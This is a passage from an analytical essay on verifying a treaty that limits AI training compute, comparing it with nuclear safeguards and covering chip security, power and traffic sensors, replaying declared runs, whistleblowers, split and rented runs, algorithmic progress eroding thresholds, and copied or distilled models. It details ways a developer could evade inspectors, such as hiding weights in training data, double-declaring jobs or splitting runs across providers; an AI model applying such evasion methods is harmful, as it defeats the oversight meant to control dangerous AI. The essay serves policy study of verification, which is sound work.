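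These features offer the closest view of a chip's work, because the chip itself handles the code and data. But the chip's owner, who may be the government under inspection, has physical control of it for years. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand an owner with that much access. They report that a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's security modules in 2020 despite its high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

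*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware mechanisms for technical feasibility and lists on-chip metering of operations among those that still need research and development. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware. The paper cites an estimate that purpose-built mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore reach wide coverage between about 2031 and 2034.

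The paper also notes that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet support jobs spread over several processors, whereas a large training run uses thousands. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation would support such jobs. In one trial on existing hardware, Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial showed that private testing is possible, but it did not measure resistance to a cheating state because the participants were cooperating.

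### Instruments outside the chip

Chips training one model together constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap would record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors could check whether the declared job would have produced it. Both governments could examine the tap's design, and owners could add taps to machines they already have. But the fastest links between chips are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips, so tapping all the traffic would require new hardware. Taps further from the chips would record less of it, and inspectors could not use encrypted traffic unless the owner shared the key.

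Sensors would support something closer to a nuclear material balance:

unexplained work = work the chips did − work the declared jobs needed

The first quantity on the right is hard to measure because no instrument outside a chip can directly read how fast it is calculating. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips run at from below 1% to about 90% of their top speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

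Suppose a site keeps 10,000 H100-class chips busy for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have averaged 30% of their top speed. If inspectors think a competent developer would have reached 40%, the run should have needed only 18 million chip-hours. The other 6 million could have gone to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work, or the developer's software could be inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest developers technical help to run their jobs faster, which would make slow runs a better sign of cheating.

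Inspectors can also estimate computation from power use, but the power needed for a given amount of computation varies with the type of calculation, the cooling and the chip's wear. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed rose and fell by 1–2% with the time of day. Repeated calculations also use power. Training programs often recalculate intermediate results to avoid storing them, and the European Commission lets developers leave these operations out of their totals. Even with perfect sensors, inspectors would have to work out how much of the computation was repeated before comparing the total with a legal limit.

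The size of the site matters as much as the precision of the instruments. If inspectors could explain 90% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 10% would be enough for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days, or in 29 days at a site with a million chips. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium. Baker and colleagues think sensors would suit a regime that can tolerate a fairly small undeclared share of computing, which probably means its early years, before better algorithms and more chips make that share dangerous.

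### Checking that a declared run is real

The balance is useful only if the declared jobs are genuine. To test a declared training job, inspectors could choose two consecutive saved copies of the model's weights, load the earlier one onto chips they trust, and repeat the training that the developer says led to the later one. Even if the developer is honest, the result rarely matches the later copy exactly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round the results differently. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with those caused by cheating.

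Inspectors who repeat randomly chosen training steps can miss a false record that a developer made by joining stages from two separate runs. If the record has 1,000 steps and only the join is false, inspectors who repeat 50 steps have a 5% chance of choosing it. They would do better to check every step with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

A developer could also hide finished weights in the training data and write "training" code that copies them out. Choosing the starting weights and the data order at random would defeat many such tricks. But the order can't be random in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data as it trains. Baker and colleagues describe the existing defences as heuristic and the experiments on them as limited, so an attacker may find a method the defences don't cover.

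A developer could run a job once and declare it twice, using the second declaration to account for chips that were doing secret work. Inspectors would have to look for near-duplicates and limit how many they accept.

A cheaper approach sorts jobs into AI training and everything else by their patterns of power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) trained on data from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If the error rate were 5% for every kind of job, the classifiers would mislabel 500 jobs a month at a data centre that runs 10,000. Nobody had systematically tested them against users who disguised training as other work.

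Data centres also use AI chips for tasks such as physics simulations and drug design. Inspectors could repeat samples of a simulation, as they would with training, or ask the owner to move the work to ordinary processors. They could also question implausible claims, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather forecasts.

### What employees could report

Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others, such as those who build and maintain the data centres.

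Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Because many staff would attend, an employer could not easily tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, so they might expose a false statement without knowing why their employer made it. Company audits with wide access to staff and files, which some researchers want for a slowdown, would use the same kind of evidence.

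A government could keep a violation within a small, vetted team and watch its members closely. If AI systems took over more of the engineering, even fewer people would know about each project. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres.

### Runs split between sites

Treaty designs that rely on finding large clusters assume that developers need many chips close together, because the chips have to exchange data during training. Chips training a 140-gigabyte model may have to exchange that amount every time they combine their changes to it, which takes about 19 minutes over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second. If they did this after every training step, they would spend most of their time waiting.

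Low-communication methods let each site train separately for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites exchanged 140 gigabytes once every six hours, the 19-minute transfer would add only about 5% to the running time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says startups have already used decentralised methods to pre-train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than frontier models, so they don't show that the method works at the scale treaties are meant to limit.

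One proposal would restrict communication between chips to less than one gigabyte a second outside an approved group. A single link at that limit could carry the 140 gigabytes in 140 seconds, about 4% of an hour. The restriction would prevent ordinary training across groups but barely slow a method that exchanged results hourly. The paper found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

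Splitting a run among cloud companies also makes each part look less suspicious. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours if the chips operate at 40% of top speed. A customer who divided this equally among ten companies for 100 days would rent about 2,900 chips from each. Sorting jobs by their power use and network traffic also becomes less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

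Inspectors would have to combine the companies' records. Baker and colleagues count scattered chips as one large cluster if one organisation controls them and, like the earlier proposals, would track chips from the factory. Tracking would not help against a run on thousands of consumer devices, because the chip register doesn't cover them, although having so many participants would make a leak more likely.

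### Chips rented from abroad

Location checks can't identify a chip's user. An inventory may correctly list a chip as being in Malaysia while a Chinese developer is renting it to train a model.

Cloud companies already have some of the missing information, because they record which chips each customer uses and for how long for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Identity checks like those banks make would cover a customer company's real owners as well as the name on the account. Providers would still have to compare records to recognise a customer that had split its work among them.

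The United States has mostly tried to control the chips instead. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restrictions cover shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, according to The Standard. Chinese companies had been training models in countries there, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In July, Nvidia warned that the proposed restrictions could materially affect its business. Regional restrictions can also affect local customers with no connection to China.

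The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips. Several lawmakers want to add it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software, but this requirement mainly concerns where the chips are.

Renting chips also makes it less clear which state should declare their use. An NPT safeguards agreement covers peaceful nuclear material on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. If a Chinese developer ran a workload on chips in Malaysia, a treaty would have to specify whether China, Malaysia or both should declare it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that failure to report would count as a sign of complicity. That would be fair only if they knew enough about their customers'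 work to recognise a violation.

### Inspection and secrecy

More evidence about how chips are used could also give a rival useful information. Daley's War on the Rocks article draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. A government needs to see enough to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

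Vaynman and Volpe found the same difficulty when they compared technologies, and they contrast missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international inspections, partly for these reasons and partly because of disputes over export controls and defensive research.

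Daley places AI clusters between these two. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their activity and the job itself. The answers could reveal how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work and which sites support national security.

Daley therefore wants a monitoring system to be "filterable", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected government can verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Baker and colleagues propose designs with a similar purpose. Inspectors could test a model on a cluster that they operate inside a building whose exits the inspected government controls. If only a "yes" or "no" leaves the building, the inspectors take out one bit of information, whereas a 140-gigabyte file of weights contains more than a trillion bits.

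A strict limit on output would protect the weights, but a rival can learn from much less data. A few kilobytes might reveal part of an algorithm. Even yes-or-no reports could show which clusters were busy and how often a laboratory started new runs, especially if the rival compared them with satellite images, electricity use and hiring. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival might later infer from the old data with better analytical tools.

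Nobody has shown that such a separation works against a hostile state, and Daley calls it conjecture. The British trial is encouraging evidence that a single developer's model can be tested in private, but a treaty would need to protect whole data centres from a foreign government with strong reasons to spy and the resources to do it.

Secrets would also be hardest to protect once inspectors suspected a violation. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows, which might include reading the developer's code. In extreme cases inspectors could demand that the owner switch off the chips while they investigate. An honest government with inefficient software could face the same demands as a violator, and would have to choose between revealing its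 secrets and leaving the suspicion unresolved.

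## Does a compute limit keep its meaning as algorithms improve?

Even if inspectors could measure every training run exactly, they would still need to know how much compute should concern them. The equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be the smallest training run that might produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban large runs, accept that nobody knows how large that run is. Its size also falls as algorithms improve.

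### The limits and the reasons for them

Governments and researchers have had to choose numbers anyway, and the main ones differ by up to 10,000 times.

| Rule | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | 10^26 | Developers have to meet transparency and incident-reporting rules | Covers the few developers at the frontier; same figure as the revoked American order |
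| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers have extra duties to assess and reduce risks | A first, adjustable sign that a model is among the most capable |
| Draft treaty, upper limit | 10^24 | Nobody may carry out the run | Caution, because the dangerous scale is unknown |
| Draft treaty, lower limit | 10^22 | Developers need approval and accept monitoring | Lets inspectors check that mid-sized runs use only approved methods |

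Both laws use compute to decide which developers deserve closer attention, and neither bans training runs, however large, so a badly chosen number does limited harm. In the EU, a developer above the limit can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the European Commission can add a model below the limit.

A ban has less room for error. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they think a limit that was too high could be catastrophic. They note that several models close to the frontier used only slightly more, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They also expected algorithms and data to improve before any treaty took effect, making a model trained at the limit more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025.

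That margin may already be gone. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with 10^24 FLOP about 15 months later. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would then allow developers to train an equally capable model.

### A month to reach the limit

The same arithmetic affects how often inspectors would have to visit. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips, running at 40% of their top speed, needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel is one month. If inspectors visited monthly, a developer could start a run the day after one visit, finish it just before the next, and copy the weights to another site before anyone arrived.

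A similar objection applies to the nuclear goal, but the time a state needs to turn plutonium into weapon components has stayed roughly the same for decades. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the site with 100,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in under 10 days after one year, and in about three days after two. Monthly visits would soon be too infrequent to detect training in time. Continuous access for inspectors, which the draft treaty proposes for monitored sites, would avoid this problem there, but not at undeclared sites.

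### How quickly the chips needed fall

Better algorithms also let a developer use a smaller site instead of finishing sooner. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor *a* each year, then after *t* years a developer who still takes 29 days needs

chips = 100,000 ÷ a^t

The table applies published estimates of *a* to a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. Its last column shows when that capability would take only 16 chips, the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site.

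| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,800 | 4.9 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 390 | 3.2 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 28 | 2.1 |

At the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement, a secret project would still need about 14 megawatts of power before cooling, which intelligence agencies might notice. At the fastest, it would need 35 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen electric kettles. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year or more, the run would also fall below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban within two years.

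A secret project could get by with even fewer chips by running them for longer. There is a limit to this, because a developer who waits can start later with better methods and hardware and still finish first. Suppose the useful work that a developer can do per day grows at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *T* that has to end on a given date then achieves an amount of work proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when

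T = 1 ÷ g

Rahman uses annual growth factors of 1.37 for computing power per dollar, 3 for algorithmic efficiency and 3.5 for spending. These give a *g* of about 2.67 a year and a longest worthwhile run of about 4.5 months. A developer willing to take that long would need about a fifth of the chips in the table, or roughly 2,300 instead of 11,000 in the first row.

### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and from a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a formula that relates prediction error to a model's size and its training data:

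error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. To represent progress, they let each weight and each piece of data count for more every year, and estimated how quickly this contribution had to grow to fit the results. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. When they pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the interval for the halving time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

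This estimate covers only pre-training. Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from reinforcement learning and other later stages, so the estimate probably understates how quickly the total compute requirement falls.

The rate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, become too easy within a few years. The study therefore combined 38 of them into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. It assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

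C = k × ln F + b

The slope *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone, and *b* represents the quality of the developer's methods and data. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). With the central estimates of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for *k*, that factor is about 6.

The answer depends on *k*, and there is little evidence for its value. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers needed groups of models that differed only in scale. They had three such groups, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. Taken separately, the groups implied yearly falls by factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the group that gave 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

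The two highest rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, used a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The slope of each line gives a rate of progress. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60× a year.

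The individual slopes ran from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, so neither the average nor the median is reliable. Some of the steepest slopes reflect early models that used compute wastefully. xAI used a lot of compute to train Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score band with far less. Scher concedes that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. When he removed Grok 3 and another model that a critic had questioned, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. His overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

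Unlike the two earlier studies, Scher's measured how fast other developers catch up with a capability once someone has achieved it, using any help they can get from existing models. Some developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, or train it on text the larger one has written. Scher's method counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute that went into the large one, which exaggerates the improvement in algorithms. But if a treaty let people keep using existing models, a secret developer could take the same shortcuts, so catch-up is probably the better measure for this purpose.

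Scores can also rise faster than useful ability, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes these problems into account. Its best guess is that better algorithms, across all stages of training, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. At a factor of 10, a capability that took 100,000 chips would take 1,000 after two years. At a factor of 2 it would take 25,000, and at a factor of 50 it would take 40.

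*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three of the lower estimates, which put improvement at about 3, 4 and 3 times a year. One is the pre-training estimate above, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of running models. They concern different quantities, so they support each other less than they seem to, and their agreement may be partly luck.

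### Can the trend continue down to small clusters?

The bottom rows of the table assume that a developer can reach a frontier capability with a very small training run. There is evidence against this for the advances that researchers understand best. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of these innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

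The largest saving came from the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, and the size of that saving depended on the scale of training. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the gains they could reproduce. For small runs, they estimate a total saving since 2012 of less than 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the 3-times-a-year trend.

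If they are right, the big savings are available mainly to developers with a lot of compute, and a hidden cluster of 28 chips would benefit much less than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024. No pair of models in their data shows a saving close to 22,000 times, and they found no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones by applying every modern improvement.

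But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results depend on extrapolating to 10^23, a run 100,000 times bigger. They did not test reinforcement learning, and they relied on published estimates for the effect of better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the progress that earlier studies credited to algorithms. In one early example of distillation, a small language model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities after training with about 3% of the compute used to train the larger one.

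Scher's data also include at least one large saving in practice. One of his lines starts in July 2024 with a Llama model of 405 billion weights and falls by a factor of about 210 in a year, ending with a model of 1.2 billion weights from the South Korean company LG. The critic who had questioned Scher's method could not explain the LG model's result. However, models that score the same on ten benchmarks may not be equally capable at dangerous tasks.

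Epoch AI calculates from the same experiments that the compute needed at 10^23 FLOP falls by a factor of 2.23 a year. At that rate, a developer would still need about 20,000 chips after two years for a capability that first took 100,000. We can't tell from any of the sources which rate applies to a particular danger, because they all measure text prediction or general test scores. Forecasts a year ahead are reasonable if they allow for a wide range. The eight-year figure in the first row of the table's last column is much more speculative.

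### Why plutonium is different

Weapon designers have also learned to build weapons with less plutonium. A mass of plutonium sustains a chain reaction if enough neutrons hit another nucleus before they escape, which depends on the mass's width compared with the distance a neutron usually travels before a hit. Squeezing the metal to twice its density halves that distance, so a sphere half as wide is enough. That sphere has an eighth of the volume at twice the density, so it contains a quarter of the plutonium.

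Bomb designers cannot keep reducing the plutonium a weapon needs every year. Explosives can compress the metal only so far, and research cannot change the number of neutrons that each fission releases. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen threefold a year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg would have become about 0.14 grams within a decade. Critics who want a lower significant quantity differ from the IAEA by a few kilograms.

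The comparison between training and enrichment fails when algorithms improve. The separative work needed to enrich natural uranium for one weapon is fixed for a given amount of waste, because it follows from the arithmetic of separating isotopes. Better equipment only does that work faster, while better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. There is presumably some minimum amount of computation for each capability, but nobody has shown what it is or that developers are close to it.

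### Large developers gain too

Falling compute requirements help the biggest developers as well as the smallest. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of greater efficiency in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends as much as before gets a better model.

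Suppose one developer can afford 10^26 FLOP and another 10^24, and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. The smaller developer will reach the larger one's original level after about 2.6 years. By then the larger developer, with the same compute, will have a model that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP. In practice its lead may be wider, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret.

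Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among a few large developers and then spread. Governments that watched those developers could use the interval to prepare, as in the argument for buying time. This supports rules that single out the largest training runs for examination, as the European and Californian laws do. A developer can be among the largest regardless of how much compute a given capability requires.

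The argument gives less support to a ban, because law-abiding developers would all stop at the same limit and the performance effect would put a secret developer who exceeded it in the lead. The argument also requires governments to accept that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread and that a few companies will stay ahead. A lead shrinks once a capability reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the largest developers have gained little from further progress.

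### Lowering the limit

Governments could instead lower the limit as algorithms become more efficient. The EU's AI Act already allows for this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a legal measure that does not need full approval by the European Parliament. The paper suggests using tests of models' abilities to decide when to change the limit.

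For the draft treaty's ban to keep its original meaning, the limit would have to fall as quickly as the compute requirement:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ban after one year | Ban after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

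If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, within two years the treaty would forbid training runs that at first needed no approval. Scher and colleagues note that the minimum size of monitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the allowance of 16 chips outside monitored sites would fall to about five after one year and two after two years. Inspections would extend to universities, hospitals and small companies doing ordinary work, and eventually to people with powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

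Negotiators would also have to choose a rate, and the estimates differ. If they planned for a threefold improvement a year and the true figure was sixteenfold, the limit would be about 28 times too high after two years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be about 28 times too low and would ban harmless work. Testing models trained just under the limit would reveal some errors, but it would identify a dangerous model only after someone had trained it, and a secret developer might have better methods than the ones tested.

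The draft treaty would let its Executive Council change the limits. That would be quicker than renegotiating them with every member, but the rest would have to accept limits that two rivals had set.

Some dangers would remain below any practical limit. *Small models, big threats (2026)* examines models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which increasingly run on cheap hardware. The harmful campaigns it studied needed only modest compute, which it argues complicates rules that focus on large models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Lowering a limit a hundredfold might therefore still allow someone to adapt an existing powerful model.

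### Restricting the research

The most direct way to preserve a limit is to stop people from finding ways around it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes their proposed treaty harder to verify, such as work on training across scattered sites. They would exempt narrow uses, such as self-driving cars.

Without such restrictions, a fixed compute limit would slow progress but not stop it. In a 2025 study, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the study's combined scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stayed constant, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year, though the true figure could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.5.

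Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite the 2024 estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 (uncertainty range 3.3 to 45.7), equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give governments warning that a limit was failing, but another invention like the transformer could make the limit several times too high before they could react. A method unrelated to current ones might need so little compute that counting chips would be useless.

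Inspectors would enforce the ban on research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also check runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for unapproved methods, since finding one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

The ban would require governments to track scientists and question them about their work, and an authoritarian government could easily abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the alternative is worse. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) points out that researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate. Governments would also have to open their secret programmes to outsiders to prove that they were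 not doing the research. Nuclear secrecy, too, only delayed the spread of enrichment.

Restrictions that only slowed algorithmic progress would still help. If they cut the yearly improvement from 6 times to 1.5 times, a developer would need about 44,000 chips after two years instead of 2,800. But slower progress would also make long secret runs more attractive, because developers would have less reason to wait for better methods. If spending and hardware stopped improving and algorithms improved 1.5 times a year, the longest worthwhile run in Rahman's model would be about two and a half years. In that time, 16 unmonitored H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount that the draft treaty would ban.

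Barnett wants governments to prepare early because he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments could raise a limit that proved too strict, but they could not make developers forget a published method. He also expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. Such systems could improve algorithms without any large training run, so inspectors would have to monitor how people used existing models.

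## Do cheap inference and copied models defeat the count?

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a compute count would have to deal with the models that already exist. A bomb-maker can use fissile material only once. A state that puts 8 kg of plutonium into one weapon needs another 8 kg for the next, so inspectors who know it holds 80 kg also know it has enough for about ten. But a developer that has used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model can copy the weights as often as it likes, and every copy works as well as the original.

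Copying also leaves no loss for material accountancy to detect. Taking plutonium from a store reduces the stock, so the balance shows a loss, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place. A thief with an ordinary connection could copy a 140-gigabyte model in about 19 minutes.

Sastry and colleagues call the ease of copying trained models a significant limitation of their comparison between compute and uranium. The closest nuclear parallel is a bomb design, which people can also copy, but historians of proliferation have found that designs alone are often not enough. A state with stolen drawings still needs the material. Published weights contain the result of training, the expensive stage, so one person with moderate knowledge of machine learning could skip it. Hackers or disloyal employees could also steal weights that a company meant to keep private. Anyone who has the weights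 can change the model's behaviour with a little further training, including by making it less safe. Nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded, though a cloud company can switch off a harmful system that runs on its own chips.

### One training run, many copies

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5.1 billion of them per token, at about two operations each, so generating one token takes roughly 10^10 FLOP.

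The table assumes that OpenAI trained the model in 100 days on H100s running at 40% of top speed. It assumes only 10% of top speed for running the finished model, because the chips then spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people read.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute to train the model | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
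| Compute to answer one question, with 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Questions that would take as much compute as the training | 48 billion |
| H100s that could train the model in 100 days | 1,400 |
| Copies that those H100s could then run at once | 280,000 |
| Copies that one H100 could run at once | 200 |

Long conversations take up memory and could make the number of copies several times lower. Even so, training the model takes far more compute than running it. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s, the number Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, would need about 24 years to train this model, but with a downloaded copy it could run about 3,100 instances at once.

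The largest models need more chips per copy, but their developers also have more chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it.

### How soon a downloadable copy appears

Stealing a model is unnecessary if a similar one is free a few months later. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it had put the average lag at three months. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

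The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026. An August 2025 study listed there found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

These lags are much shorter than the delay that compute controls might otherwise create. The earlier estimate of about 3.2 years assumed that everyone outside the controls would have to train their own model. If a company publishes an equivalent model after seven months, the delay is seven months.

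A treaty could lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers also need a lot of compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly six times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors who could enforce that limit would stop the next such model before it was published, but they could do nothing about the models already published.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In the strictest version, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Outsiders usually cannot see all of these probabilities, so they train on the teacher's written answers instead.

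Epoch AI notes in an article written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind that rules usually leave out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, as the European guidelines do. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling a much larger one, whose training compute would not count toward either model's total under such rules.

Collecting the teacher model's answers takes little compute. Suppose the teacher needs 100 times as much compute per token as gpt-oss-120b. Producing a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would then take about 10^22 FLOP, or 1/500 of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. This might look like an ordinary customer's traffic in a cloud company's records, and it would not appear in a chip inventory.

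In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. The accusation does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying, and outsiders can't easily separate that share from the developers' own advances. For a safeguards regime, whether the copying was legal matters less than how well distillation works. If it works well, a developer can stay below a training limit by drawing on compute that someone else has used. Chatham House's proposal to control who may query a model, and at what scale, addresses this problem more directly than any count of chips.

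### Training after pre-training

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length before it answers.

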